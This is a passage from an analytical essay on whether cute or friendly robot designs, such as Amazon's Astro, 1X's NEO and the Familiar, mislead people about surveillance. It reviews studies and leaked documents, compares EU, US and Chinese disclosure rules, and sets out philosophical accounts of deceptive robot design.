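| Unsure about that, but a housekeeping robot would be awesome | 409 | 47% |
| Awful and a total breach of privacy | 340 | 39% |
| What they had always dreamed of | 73 | 8% |
| Happy to let it train in their home | 48 | 6% |

The knitted suit did not stop people from worrying. But the question mentioned the data, so the poll cannot show whether they would have thought of it unprompted. Lacey and Caudwell doubt that they would. Fewer than one in 500 followers answered, and nobody had to decide whether to buy anything. A proper test would show some people a robot with a cute exterior and others the same robot with a plain one. Both groups would choose its privacy settings, learn exactly what it records and then choose again. If cuteness is a dark pattern, the people who saw the cute version should change their settings more than those who saw the plain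 one.

### Which robot seems most private

The claim about feelings and data has more direct support. In *A Qualitative Observational Video-Based Study on Perceived Privacy in Social Robots* (2024), Lindblom, Van Otterdijk and Torresen showed videos of three robots to 50 people with little or no experience of robots. The robots were PLEO, a toy dinosaur; Pepper, the childlike humanoid from the Drexel and Ghent experiments; and TIAGo, which looks mechanical and asymmetrical.

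Participants thought PLEO preserved their privacy best, followed by Pepper and then TIAGo, which they found hard to interpret. Lindblom and colleagues suggest that a cute appearance may make people trust a robot more and therefore be willing to share their data. They call the possible result "data myopia" and, like Lacey and Caudwell, discuss cuteness as a dark pattern.

The findings describe how private the robots seemed to participants, not what each one records, where it stores the recordings or who can see them. PLEO, a toy dinosaur, may well send less data to anyone than a research robot does. If so, it deserved its ranking, but people could not have learned that from its face. Pepper's privacy also depends on who has set it up. In the Drexel experiment, a hidden person controlled it throughout, and a video of it chatting would have looked much the same if nobody had been controlling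 it. People said it was hard to tell with TIAGo, and that may therefore have been the most accurate response to all three robots.

The ranking may also not be due to cuteness. The robots differ in size, shape and apparent purpose, and Pepper has large eyes and a childlike body but still seemed more invasive than the dinosaur. People may expect an animal not to understand what it overhears, which would mislead them about an animal-shaped robot even if it was not especially cute.

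In *Cute Surveillance*, Sumner (2025) uses the title phrase for products that turn being watched into entertainment and play. One is a home camera made to look like a white kitten, with a detachable cover that has ears. Another is Ulo, an owl with animated eyes. Sumner, a literary scholar, argues that people stop seeing such a device as a camera because they see it so plainly as something else.

Sumner's main evidence comes from marketing and from a novel, Samanta Schweblin's *Little Eyes*, in which people buy toy animals that strangers anywhere in the world can steer around their homes. The novel shows how attachment to a machine could turn into curiosity about the person controlling it, but not how often real owners forget that a camera is there. People who buy the kitten know it is a camera because the shop sells it as one, but their guests may not know. Sumner also describes a February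 2024 fault that showed about 13,000 users of Wyze security cameras footage from other people's homes. A cute cover would not have caused or prevented that fault, but it might have affected where people were willing to put the camera.

### Amazon's Astro and strangers

In September 2021, Amazon announced Astro, a small wheeled robot with expressive eyes on a screen and a camera on an extending mast, at an introductory price of $999. Amazon said the robot would give owners "peace of mind". Within hours, Vice published leaked internal documents that described much more bluntly how it would patrol a home.

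Owners would first "enroll" the faces and voices of people likely to be in the house. On patrol, Astro would drive from one scan point to the next, looking and listening for anything unusual. If it found a person it did not recognise, it would try to identify them for up to 30 seconds. If it failed, it would follow them until someone turned off its "Sentry" mode. While following them, it would generally record audio and video and automatically upload the recording for the owner to watch. An owner could switch off "stranger investigation" to make the robot ignore strangers.

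The documents also said that Astro would usually keep 1 to 1.5 metres away from people, but would come within 40 centimetres when someone was buying something from Amazon, so that they could see the screen. It was supposed to seem as if it "wants" to be around humans without getting underfoot. To carry out this friendly behaviour well, it had to track people and learn where in the house they walked and gathered.

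Amazon disputed parts of the leaked account. It told Vice that Astro processed much of its data on the device and stored face identification there. In PetaPixel's *Amazon Astro* (2021), the company says that the robot streams no images or video while navigating, and shows an indicator when it does stream. That claim is compatible with the leaked account, because patrolling for strangers is different from navigating. The documents also described a product in development, so the robot that customers received may have behaved differently.

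Two developers who worked on Amazon's Astro told Vice that their version recognised people badly. One called using it for home security "laughable" and predicted that it would fall down stairs. Amazon called such descriptions "simply inaccurate" and said it had tested the robot for tens of thousands of hours. If the developers were right, Astro could mislead both guests and owners. A guest might not expect a robot with big eyes to follow and record them, while an owner might trust it to catch a burglar it might not notice. Poor face recognition would also make Astro treat more friends and relatives as strangers.

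Nobody seems to have surveyed owners or guests about what they believed, but the press soon turned critical. Gizmodo called Astro both "doe-eyed" and a nightmare. It also attributed the description of Astro as "first and foremost" a surveillance device to the leaked documents, but those were Vice's own words. The contrast between the robot's eyes and its patrol instructions gave journalists a better story, much as Spot's fame did in New York. Still, they learned about the 30-second rule from a leak, and no one could have worked it out by looking at the robot.

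### A knitted suit and a remote operator

The Norwegian-American company 1X opened pre-orders for its robot NEO on October 28, 2025. NEO is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and costs $20,000, or $499 a month. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the company's launch announcement, describes it as "approachable and comfortable to be around", with a soft knit suit and shoes in tan, gray or dark brown.

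NEO is also soft under its suit. Its body is a flexible polymer lattice, and motors pull on tendons to move its limbs gently. Someone who judges from its appearance that it is safer to bump into than a metal robot may well be right. But according to the announcement, NEO can also lift more than 68 kilograms, which few people would guess from its knitted suit.

People are more likely to misjudge who is doing the housework. According to the announcement, NEO "automates everyday chores", and owners can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it through any chore it doesn't yet know. Open Forum's *The washingbot diaries* (2026) says more plainly that an employee in a virtual reality headset takes over the robot and can see whatever it sees inside the house, and that the company records the session so the robot can learn from it. The Jerusalem Post reports that Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, admitted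 that human operators would do most of the work at first.

In most of the earlier cases, the danger was that people would underestimate a robot. A NEO owner who thinks the software folds the laundry overestimates the robot, and so doesn't realise that a stranger is operating it and can see the room through its cameras. This mistake could be easier to make with a robot that chats fluently and remembers earlier conversations, as NEO is supposed to.

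1X has promised several protections. The Jerusalem Post says that owners use an app to decide when an operator can take control, and can blur people and mark rooms as off limits. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* adds that operators take over only on request and that the robot's ears light up blue when they do. These protections give owners far more control over NEO than a passer-by has over a K5. But according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, Børnich also treats privacy as a sliding scale, because NEO works better the more data its owner shares. An owner who blurs everyone and restricts which rooms it can enter may find that the $20,000 robot cannot do much.

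### What NEO's buyers agreed to

The documents that customers accepted at launch contained much less information than the interviews. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), anyone who pre-orders declares that they have read and consent to the company's privacy policy. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated the day before the launch, covers names, payment details, cookies and job applications, but does not mention the robot's cameras, microphones or the people who can operate it.

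| Matter | What 1X or its chief executive said, according to the press | Pre-order terms and privacy policy, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operators who can see into the home | Buyers will be asked to agree to this | Not mentioned |
| Training AI on data from the home | Owners can always opt out | Not mentioned |
| Blurred people and no-go areas | Included | Not mentioned |
| Cancelling before purchase | – | Deposit refundable until 14 days after an invitation to order |
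| Returning the robot | Subscribers can return it at the end of the term | Left to later documents |

This may be innocent, since pre-order buyers don't yet have a robot that could record them. Under the terms, customers will see a separate Terms of Sale before they buy, and they can still get their deposit back for two weeks after 1X invites them to order. A careful customer can therefore read the important document before paying in full. 1X may also have replaced the October 2025 versions since then.

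However, people decide whether they want a robot long before they read the Terms of Sale. When they were deciding about this one, they had a launch announcement, a film of the robot and a privacy policy about a website. The pre-order terms also describe all product information as "no more than a general illustration", so the blue ears and the blurring were not yet contractual promises.

The company's statements about data are not quite consistent, either. According to 1X's FAQ, as quoted by TechRadar, the company does not sell the data or use it to build a profile of the owner, and anyone can opt out of helping to improve NEO. But The Jerusalem Post reports Børnich as saying that 1X would ask pre-order customers to let operators look into their homes and collect training data, because the company could not improve the robot without it. Perhaps owners can let an operator do a chore but refuse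 to let 1X train on the recording, though buyers would need to know whether this is possible.

By late 2026, NEO was still far from doing housework by itself. In January, 1X (2026) announced a model that was supposed to let the robot attempt tasks with objects it had never encountered. In July, Vargas (2026) wrote in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO's touch-sensitive hands were impressive, but that the robot could not yet do everyday chores reliably on its own. In October, Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры* (2026) reported that customers could buy NEO but that an operator in a headset controlled it. According to Notebookcheck's *1X NEO*, 1X planned to deliver the first robots to American homes by the end of the year. OODA Loop notes that the company had not specified which functions would work without human help at launch.

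As with Astro, NEO's looks did not delay scrutiny. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Its *Privacy Risks Highlighted as 1X Technologies Launches NEO Humanoid Robot for Homes* (2025) records the launch as a concern because of the cameras, microphones and remote operators, but says that no actual harm had been reported. 1X may have drawn some of this attention by telling journalists about the operators, and a less open company might have faced fewer questions.

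### The Familiar and the case for an approachable look

The newest robot of this kind, the Familiar, is furry, about the size of a dog, and much cuter than NEO. Colin Angle, a co-founder of the company behind the Roomba, unveiled a prototype in May 2026, and its makers expect to start selling it in 2027. According to *The AI experts behind this adorable robot* (Banino, 2026), it is supposed to learn its owners' routines, feelings and moods. It might nuzzle someone who is stressed, or nudge someone who has been staring at a phone for too long.

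Law professor Ryan Calo used the Familiar as an example in a Wall Street Journal essay that June, *House Robots Are Coming—and They Will Be Dangerously Cute*. He describes it as ambling from room to room and logging information about its owners, and points out that any machine with an internet connection brings security risks. Tech Policy Lab's *Human vulnerability to ‘cuteness’ could open door for robots, Co-Director opines* (2026) quotes him as saying that the basic problem with any technology in the home, "let alone cute technology", is that "someone else designed and controls it".

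As he words it, cuteness makes an existing problem worse. A plain speaker with a microphone poses the same basic problem, and removing the Familiar's fur would not give its owner control of the software. The fur matters if people who love a robot are slower to switch it off, read about an update or move it out of the bedroom. That is plausible because cuteness is strongly associated with wanting to care for a robot, but no one has yet observed owners to find out.

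The makers reply with the serious argument that people will not accept care or company from a machine that frightens them. A home robot cannot help a lonely or disabled person who refuses to have it in the room, perhaps out of exaggerated fear. Salon (2026) describes a backlash against humanoids and says that companies are betting on cute machines instead. As part of that backlash, Southwest Airlines banned humanoids from its planes after one called Stewie occupied a seat on a flight to Las Vegas.

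A cute look may also give people more realistic expectations of a robot's competence. At a demonstration that Robohub reported on, a speaker named Danforth said that owners would tolerate mistakes from an adorable robot because nobody expects pets or small children to behave perfectly. That tolerance is reasonable when a robot drops socks, but it would be a mistake when a robot sends a recording to the wrong person.

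Ira Renfrew, a co-founder of the company that makes the Familiar, also answers the charge that such a robot exploits people's affection. He told Banino that it has no screen, feed or notifications, and that the company does not profit from the time people spend with it. If so, the company has less reason than a social network to make its product addictive. But his answer does not address worries about data. The robot's care depends on monitoring, because it has to observe people closely to notice that someone is stressed or has not moved for an hour. Renfrew compares the Familiar to an Apple Watch or an Oura ring, which also help people by collecting intimate information about them. Those devices mostly measure the person who chose to wear them, while a robot that walks around the house observes everyone in it.

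### Buyers and everyone else in the home

A buyer has protections that the bystanders in earlier cases lacked. Someone who dislikes 1X's terms can cancel, an option people in Huntington Park did not have with the K5. According to Fortune (2025), subscribers must commit to six months, which comes to $2,994. They can return the robot when the term ends, according to AiNews. Returning it would end the monitoring, but the company might still use what it had already learned. A buyer also has more reason than a passer-by to find out how the machine works.

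Supporters of these robots also argue, according to BGR, that people already give up privacy when they let a housekeeper or an electrician into their home. The comparison is fair for a scheduled visit by an operator whom the company has vetted. But a housekeeper does not usually record the visit, and everyone at home can see that she is there. Robots also add a hacking risk. Longreads (2025) warns that remote access to them could give attackers physical access to a house.

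Other people in the home have not agreed to the same trade-off as the owner. McGee told TechRadar that the data from a robot like NEO can contain real-time video of everyone in the household, including children. An owner can set no-go areas in the app, but a teenager or a lodger may not have it. Astro's owner also chose which faces the robot would recognize, so it could classify a babysitter as a stranger if nobody had enrolled her face.

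Guests know the least about the robot. 1X says NEO can open the door for them from its first day. A guest who meets this soft, quiet robot may notice that its ears are blue, but the colour is a useful warning only to people who already know it means a person is watching.

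## What existing disclosure rules would tell a passer-by

People who meet a robot they didn't buy have rarely read its terms or privacy policy, so what they know about it depends on what they can see and what someone is required to tell them. Laws in Europe, the United States and China require companies to disclose certain facts about AI systems and other products, but these laws mostly protect users and buyers, and a passer-by would learn little from the disclosures.

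Existing disclosure rules would tell a passer-by little about what a robot can do. In a hypothetical example, a private security company runs a robot with a soft, rounded shell in a shopping street. The robot records video, compares faces and licence plates with a list, and lets remote staff take over the steering. It carries no weapon. A passer-by might want to know all of this, including that the robot is unarmed, since some of the people Marcu and colleagues interviewed feared that a security robot could have a taser or a gun.

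### Europe's duty to reveal AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, comes closest to covering this encounter. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amendment called the AI Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 but did not change the substance of the transparency duties. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists only one grace period, which ended on 2 December 2026 and applied to marking AI-generated content, a duty that has little to do with a patrol robot.

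Article 50(1) applies to the provider, the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people know they are interacting with AI by the time the interaction begins. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), one purpose of this duty is to help people "calibrate their trust", much as Lee and See used the term. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

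The woman may not be interacting with the robot. The European Commission says interaction requires a two-way exchange that is conversational or responsive, though it can be physical. Its list of systems that interact with people includes humanoid robots and robotic pets, but not systems that only collect data passively, such as a door that opens by recognising faces. If the patrol robot rolls past the woman while filming her, its maker probably doesn't have to give her notice under Article 50(1). The maker probably does have to if the robot greets her and answers a question. The case is harder if the robot stops because she has stepped into its path. She has acted and it has responded, but they have hardly had an exchange.

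The duty to disclose depends on how much a robot interacts with people. A robot that silently runs facial recognition on everyone in the street may therefore have less to disclose than one that talks to passers-by without running it.

Even a talking robot needs no notice if it is obvious that people are dealing with AI. The European Commission wants companies to use this exception only when an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they were dealing with AI. The exception is easier to claim for a robot with visible mechanical parts than for one that closely imitates a living thing. A company cannot rely on it when the audience includes children or other vulnerable people to whom the use of AI is less obvious. The Commission lists a robotic pet that looks very much like the real animal among its examples of systems that still need a notice.

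Under Article 50(1), appearance matters only because it could hide the fact that something is artificial. Few people would mistake a padded patrol robot for a living creature, but its shell might make them think it is harmless, and the article does not address that mistake.

If the robot does give a notice, the European Commission would accept a spoken statement at the start of a conversation or a prominent label, preferably with other signals. It would not accept a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions or at a web address. These requirements are sensible, but the message can be as short as "You are interacting with an AI system." The woman could have guessed that, and she would still not know that the robot had compared her face with a list.

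If the robot counted as an AI agent, the woman would also learn who had sent it, though not who was steering it. The European Commission says that agents must also disclose the person on whose behalf they are acting. Its examples are systems that make bookings, manage correspondence or negotiate contracts, so it is unclear whether a patrol robot would qualify.

### The person behind the machine

Article 50(1) is for people who might mistake AI for a human. People who meet a robot can also fail to realise that a person is controlling it, as many did in the Harvard dormitory experiment.

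If a remote guard speaks to the woman through the patrol robot, she is talking to a human, so the maker's duty to disclose AI under Article 50(1) does not cover those words. The European Commission says a company cannot avoid the duty just by keeping a human available to step in, but the duty does not require anyone to mention that human. A notice reading "This is an AI system" could even make the woman more confident that nobody is watching. NEO's ears turn blue when an operator takes over, which Article 50(1) does not require.

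### A notice for guessing her age, but not for recognising her

Article 50(3) applies to the deployer, the organisation using the system, which here is the security company. The company must inform everyone exposed to a system that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, or that uses such data to sort people into categories. The duty covers children and applies even if the company analyses the recordings later. The European Commission gives the example of an exhibition room where cameras assign visitors to age groups. A visible notice at each entrance would be enough.

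The invented robot appears to fall outside this duty. It checks whether a face belongs to a particular person on a list, whereas the European Commission gives age and gender as examples of categories. Counting "on the list" as a category would stretch the definition, though a lawyer could argue for it. Licence plates are not biometric data in any case. Oddly, the company would have to tell the woman if its robot guessed her age from her face, but apparently not if the robot recognised her.

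Where the duty does apply, the notice can be brief, because the deployer doesn't have to say why it is using the system. The European Commission notes that EU data protection law requires that information separately, and suggests that deployers can sometimes combine the two notices. For the invented robot, a data protection notice is more promising, since it should at least tell the woman what the recordings are for.

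A moving camera makes it harder to put such a notice where people will see it in time. A sign at the door works for an exhibition room because visitors pass it before the cameras film them. A patrol robot comes towards people in an open street and has probably filmed a passer-by before she can read a label on its side. The same problem applies to Serve's delivery robots in Australia, which carry a notice with a QR code.

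Article 26(11) of the AI Act may also apply. It requires deployers of high-risk systems that make decisions about people, or help to make them, to tell those people about the system. If the robot's face matching counts as high-risk and a guard uses it to decide whom to stop, the security company might have to inform the people concerned. But the Omnibus postponed this duty. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the systems listed in the Act's third annex.

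### Exceptions for the police and for private owners

The woman could be entitled to even less if the police ran the robot. Article 50(1) does not apply to systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes, as long as there are safeguards for other people's rights. The European Commission says public authorities other than the police can use this exception too. The exception in Article 50(3) is slightly looser, because the law only has to permit the use and does not have to explicitly authorise using the system without notice.

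The exception would not cover the same robot giving directions to tourists, and it would need to identify itself as AI while doing so. The exception also doesn't apply to systems that the public can use to report crimes. Huntington Park's K5 had an emergency button that people expected to summon help. If a similar robot in Europe used AI to take a report, its maker would have to make sure callers knew they were not talking to a person.

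Private owners are exempt because the AI Act places no deployer duties on people who use a system for purely personal purposes. If someone's home robot reads emotions, the owner would not have to give guests the Article 50(3) notice, but the robot's maker would still have to design it to identify itself as AI.

Companies that break the Article 50 rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission. The penalties give companies a strong reason to provide the required notice, but no reason to include more than the rules require.

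### What counts as deception in the United States

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive trade practices. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog (2015) examined how this power would apply to robots in *Unfair and Deceptive Robots*. A practice is deceptive if a company's claim or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important, to the consumer's detriment.

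The FTC requires a company to disclose a fact when people would otherwise be misled, but it does not require every robot to carry a list of its functions. Hartzog quotes the agency's caution that not every omission is deceptive, even if the missing information would have helped consumers. So what the woman learns depends partly on what the security company has already said. If the company advertised that the robot used its cameras only to avoid obstacles, the face matching would make that claim deceptive, but the case for deception would be weaker if it had said nothing about the cameras.

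Companies also make different claims about their robots. In *Promises, Promises*, Gunawan, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) found that social robots vary widely in how, and how fully, they communicate their intelligent features. A law that mainly corrects misleading claims will therefore leave people with uneven information.

Most of the deceptive demonstrations that Hartzog describes made a product look better than it was. The FTC alleged that Campbell's had put marbles in a bowl to make its soup seem to contain more vegetables, and that a Volvo had survived a monster truck in an advertisement because someone had reinforced its frame. He compares these with robot videos that speed up the machine's movements or show features that don't exist yet. A soft shell on a patrol robot might instead make the machine seem to do less than it does. The legal definition could cover that too, but the examples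 offer less guidance about such cases.

The FTC's spyware cases are closer to the woman's situation. The agency treated secret data collection as unfair partly because people could not reasonably avoid a harm they could not see. Hartzog asks when a robot's surveillance becomes similar, and whether it has to be undetectable or just not obvious. The patrol robot is a good test because the woman may see its camera but cannot see the software that compares her face with a list. But an unfair practice must also cause substantial injury, which has usually meant financial loss or a risk to health and safety. A small harm to many people can count, so the company's best defence might be that a face check does no harm at all when it finds no match.

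Hartzog also considers robots that secretly depend on a remote operator. People may tell such a robot things they would not tell a person. He compares the practice with pretexting, in which someone obtains private information by pretending to be somebody else, but he does not say exactly when the practice would become illegal. That question would be much more pressing for a patrol robot that chatted with shoppers while its staff listened than for one whose staff only steered it around a bench.

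### Cuteness as something to disclose

Of the legal analyses here, Hartzog's deals most directly with friendly design. He cites Boxie, a robot that MIT researchers built to coax stories out of people, to show that people will give a robot access and personal information because it is "adorable and unthreatening".

Boxie disclosed more than this description suggests. It told people that it came from the MIT Media Lab and was making a film that would appear on the lab's website. They could press a green button to take part or a red one to send it away. Article 50(1) alone would not guarantee that the woman in the shopping street learned who was collecting the material or why, or that she had a choice about taking part. Boxie's friendly design did not prevent clear disclosure, although people who found it charming may have pressed the green button too readily.

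Hartzog asks, but does not answer, whether a robot sales assistant should have to reveal that its cuteness is meant to extract information. He also imagines a robot vacuum cleaner with round eyes that tells its owner it will die without a paid software upgrade. He considers this kind of manipulation the least clear area for the FTC, because exploiting emotional attachment can be harder to spot than deception, and consistent rules against it are even harder to work out.

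The FTC could also object to a robot's design even if its maker has made no false statement. It has challenged software whose default settings shared people's files, and Hartzog argues that the same approach would logically apply to robots. Applying it to a soft shell would be a considerable step, though, because the file-sharing software exposed people's data, while a shell at most makes people less likely to ask about their data.

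The FTC judges a disclosure by whether it is prominent, easy to understand, placed where people will look and close to the claim it qualifies. Hartzog usefully points out that a robot can often meet these conditions better than a printed contract, because it can warn people when the information matters, by speaking, showing a red light or raising a palm. The invented robot could tell people as it approached that it matches faces.

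The woman's greatest difficulty may be that she is not a customer. *Who Regulates the Robots?* (Kaminski, 2015), a review of Hartzog's article, cites Meg Jones's point that the FTC is not particularly well equipped to deal with the "Internet of Other People's Things". Because the agency's authority covers commerce, it could act more easily against a manufacturer that made misleading claims about a police robot than against the police who used it.

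### China's rules for emotional companions

China's newest rules address emotional influence more directly than Article 50 does. The Interim Measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, as Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reported. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction.

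Providers must tell users that they are interacting with AI, not a real person. If users show signs of excessive dependence, providers must remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. The rules also forbid providers to encourage emotional dependence or to use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. These practices resemble dark patterns, an idea that Lacey and Caudwell applied to cute home robots.

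The patrol robot would almost certainly fall outside the rules, because it offers no continuing emotional relationship. Latham & Watkins note that the rules exclude even customer service and work assistants. The duty to disclose AI also applies only to users, and the woman is not a user.

A companion robot would come closer to qualifying. One that talked and acted as a friend probably would qualify, but a furry robot like the Familiar might not, because it may not be imitating a person at all. If the rules exclude animal-like robots, they could miss some of the cutest ones.

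The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) describes a separate new system of standards in China for humanoid robots and other AI with a body. The standards address physical safety and responsibility for harm.

### Rules for councils and robot makers

Other rules could help the woman indirectly. New York City's POST Act and California's AB 481 would be relevant if a police department used the robot, but they inform councils and residents rather than people at the scene. A resident who had followed the matter might recognise the robot and know what it does, while a visitor would know only what she could see.

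These laws may still matter more for oversight than a label on the robot would, because a council can refuse to pay for a machine or limit its use. In Huntington Park, the public learned what the K5 could do only after the city had leased it. Earlier disclosure would let a council and its residents ask about face matching before the robot was on patrol.

Technical standards are for the people who design and make robots. IEEE 7001 concerns transparency, BS 8611 concerns ethical hazards, and ISO 13482 sets safety requirements for personal care robots. Critics say ISO 13482 does not fit public spaces. A care robot's maker can plan for its user, but the invented patrol robot would meet strangers who never chose to be near it. It could also be safe to bump into and still match faces without disclosing it.

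The fourth of the UK research councils' 2010 principles for robotics addresses appearance more directly. It opposes deceptive design that exploits vulnerable users. The principle is guidance, not law, and the patrol robot would not clearly breach it. Someone would have to show that the soft shell was deceptive rather than just pleasant, and that the security company was exploiting vulnerable people. The word "users" is a further obstacle, because passers-by are not using the robot.

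### What the woman would know

The table shows what these laws and the British principle would require someone to tell the woman as she walks past. A dash means she would learn nothing on the spot. The last column shows whether each rule addresses the robot's soft, friendly look.

| Rule | Sensors | Data use | Controller | Weapons | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | – | – | Perhaps whom it acts for, if it counts as an AI agent | – | – |
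| EU AI Act, Article 50(3) | – | Only if it infers emotions or sorts people by traits such as age | – | – | – |
| US ban on deceptive practices | Only if silence would mislead | Only if silence would mislead | Only if silence would mislead | Only if silence would mislead | Unsettled |
| China's human-like AI rules | – | – | – | – | – |
| POST Act and AB 481 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Fourth UK principle | – | – | – | – | Opposes deceptive design that exploits vulnerable users |

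Under European data protection law, the woman would also be told at least the reasons for the recording, so data use is the column she has the best chance of filling. The controller column is weaker than it looks, because she could not tell from a security company's name whether one of its staff was watching her at that moment.

Almost none of the existing disclosure rules cover weapons. Some laws and bills restrict armed robots, but a ban on weapons does not oblige anyone to tell a passer-by that a particular robot has none. This gap affects people who fear the robot too much. The woman might cross the street to avoid a taser that doesn't exist, and the company would be free to leave her in doubt, which it might prefer if it wanted the robot to deter thieves.

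None of the laws in the table clearly requires a company to explain or change a robot's soft shell. Under Article 50(1), a robot's looks matter only to whether people can tell that it is AI. The FTC might be able to treat a design as deceptive, but Hartzog left open whether cuteness could be enough. Only the British principle specifically addresses deceptive design, and it is not binding.

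## Should disclosure rules govern friendly appearance?

Existing rules hardly cover a robot's soft shell or large eyes, so lawmakers would need new ones to regulate them. There is a good case for a narrow ban on misleading features, such as eyes that close while a camera keeps recording. The case for regulating friendly looks in general is much weaker, because a plain robot can hide the same sensors as a cute one. Any duty to disclose sensors should therefore apply to both.

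### When a friendly look deceives

In *Robot Betrayal*, the philosopher John Danaher sets three conditions for robotic deception. The robot must use a signal, the signal must violate the expectations people normally attach to it, and the violation must serve an ulterior end. The signal can be speech, behaviour or physical appearance. The end can be the robot's own or someone else's, such as its manufacturer's, so Danaher recommends always asking whose motives a robot's signals serve.

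He then distinguishes three kinds of deception by what the false signal is about.

*External state deception* concerns the world outside the robot. For example, a medical robot might mislead patients about their health to sell them treatment they don't need.

In *superficial state deception*, a robot appears to have a capacity or inner state that it lacks. For example, it might seem to look at someone although it cannot see.

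*Hidden state deception* conceals a capacity or inner state that the robot does have.

Danaher finds little new in the first kind, because he thinks the rules for human liars should also apply to robots. He thinks the second is usually not deception. People can judge one another's feelings only by behaviour, and he argues that the same evidence should count for robots. People should not conclude from painted eyes alone that a robot can see, but they can check whether it describes their clothes correctly or follows them with its gaze. Critics object that if behaviour settles the matter, nobody could establish that a robot had faked an inner state. Danaher can reply that a false signal will be inconsistent with the robot's other behaviour. The dispute matters less for cameras than for feelings, since a technician can open the robot and check for a camera.

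He considers the third kind the gravest because it can amount to betrayal. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Avishai Margalit. "Thick" relations, such as those with family and friends, rest on a shared history and carry duties of loyalty. "Thin" relations, such as buying something from a stranger, carry few duties beyond the contract. Danaher argues that a companion robot can enter a thick relation with its user, and that secret recording then betrays the user in a way that secret recording by a website does not.

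The argument gives bystanders much less protection. Danaher puts robot baristas and driverless cars in the thin category, where contracts and user agreements largely set the duties. A passer-by has no such agreement with the owner of a patrol robot. Danaher also expects people to want their companion robots to tell some lies to outsiders on their behalf, much as a father might cover for his son, and those outsiders include guests in the house.

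Coggins (2025) argues that people cannot be friends with robots, because friendship requires a kind of honest communication about one's life that robots cannot offer. If that is right, there may be no friendship to betray. But someone who undresses in front of a robot that is secretly filming still loses their privacy.

Most people seem to share Danaher's view of hidden capacities. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) describes an experiment in which 498 people each read about one kind of robot deception, set in medical, cleaning or retail work. They disapproved most of the hidden kind, in which a housecleaning robot filmed a visitor without her knowledge. However, each kind of deception had its own story, so people may have been reacting partly to the setting, since a lie that comforts a patient has an obvious excuse that secret filming lacks.

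### Cloth over a camera and eyes that close

The idea that a robot's eyes should be honest comes from *Averting Robot Eyes* (Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues, 2017), which proposes five principles for home robots: collect little data, state its purpose, limit its use, give people continuing feedback and a say, and practise "honest anthropomorphism". The paper's example of dishonest anthropomorphism is a robot whose eyes turn away from someone while a hidden camera keeps recording them.

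In *Robot Eyes Wide Shut*, Leong and Selinger (2019) classify forms of dishonest anthropomorphism and the harms they can cause. As Danaher summarises their argument, human-like features automatically lead people to expect human limits. A person who looks away cannot watch you, so people relax when a robot looks away, even if it can still see them. Leong and Selinger want robots to signal clearly what they are doing and where they differ from humans. Danaher agrees about the danger but objects that they treat pretending to have a capacity and hiding one as the same fault.

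Two hypothetical robots show how much a robot's signals about its cameras matter. One has a fabric cover over its cameras and gives no signal about them. The other has painted eyes with lids that close, as if it had stopped watching, while cameras elsewhere on its body keep recording. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) also raises this possibility.

| Danaher's condition | Fabric over the cameras | Eyes that close during recording |
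|---|---|---|
| The robot uses a signal | Perhaps, since cloth suggests softness | Yes |
| The signal violates people's expectations | No, if the robot really is gentle | Yes, because closed eyes normally cannot see |
| This serves an ulterior end | Perhaps, if the cloth is there to make filming easier | Yes, if someone wants footage that people would otherwise avoid giving |

The closing eyes are clearly deceptive if they serve that purpose, while the fabric is mostly an omission. The difference affects careful people most. An employee who sees the cloth can still wonder what is under it and ask, but someone who checks the other robot's eyes before reading out a bank card number is misled by a sensible precaution.

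The fabric could still do more harm. The closing eyes mislead people only while they are shut, but an employee who never suspects a camera may be off guard all day. A ban on false signals would cover the closing eyes but not the fabric. A duty to disclose cameras would cover both robots, as well as a metal one with a lens behind tinted glass.

A fabric covering is closer to deceptive when it makes a robot look like something people don't expect to watch them. Yves Béhar designed Cobalt's robot to match office furniture, which doesn't normally have cameras. But few employees would mistake a machine of that height, with a screen and wheels, for furniture.

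Words can mislead people just as a robot's eyelids can. *Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field* (2021) warns that when researchers talk about a robot's "eyes", participants may not realise that the robot is recording them. A company that shows customers where a robot's eyes are should also show them where its cameras are.

Grossman (2018), in *Block that metaphor*, reports a suggestion from a privacy law conference that rules should target abuse rather than honesty in design, since all design nudges people and laws already forbid unfair and deceptive practices. Courts would then not have to decide whether a feature such as a robot's eyelid is deceptive. However, this approach would help the person at the bank only after someone had misused the footage and been caught.

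### The argument for a notice

A law requiring friendly-looking robots to carry a notice would rest on four premises: their appearance misleads people, bystanders cannot find out the facts for themselves, a notice would correct their mistakes, and it would cost little.

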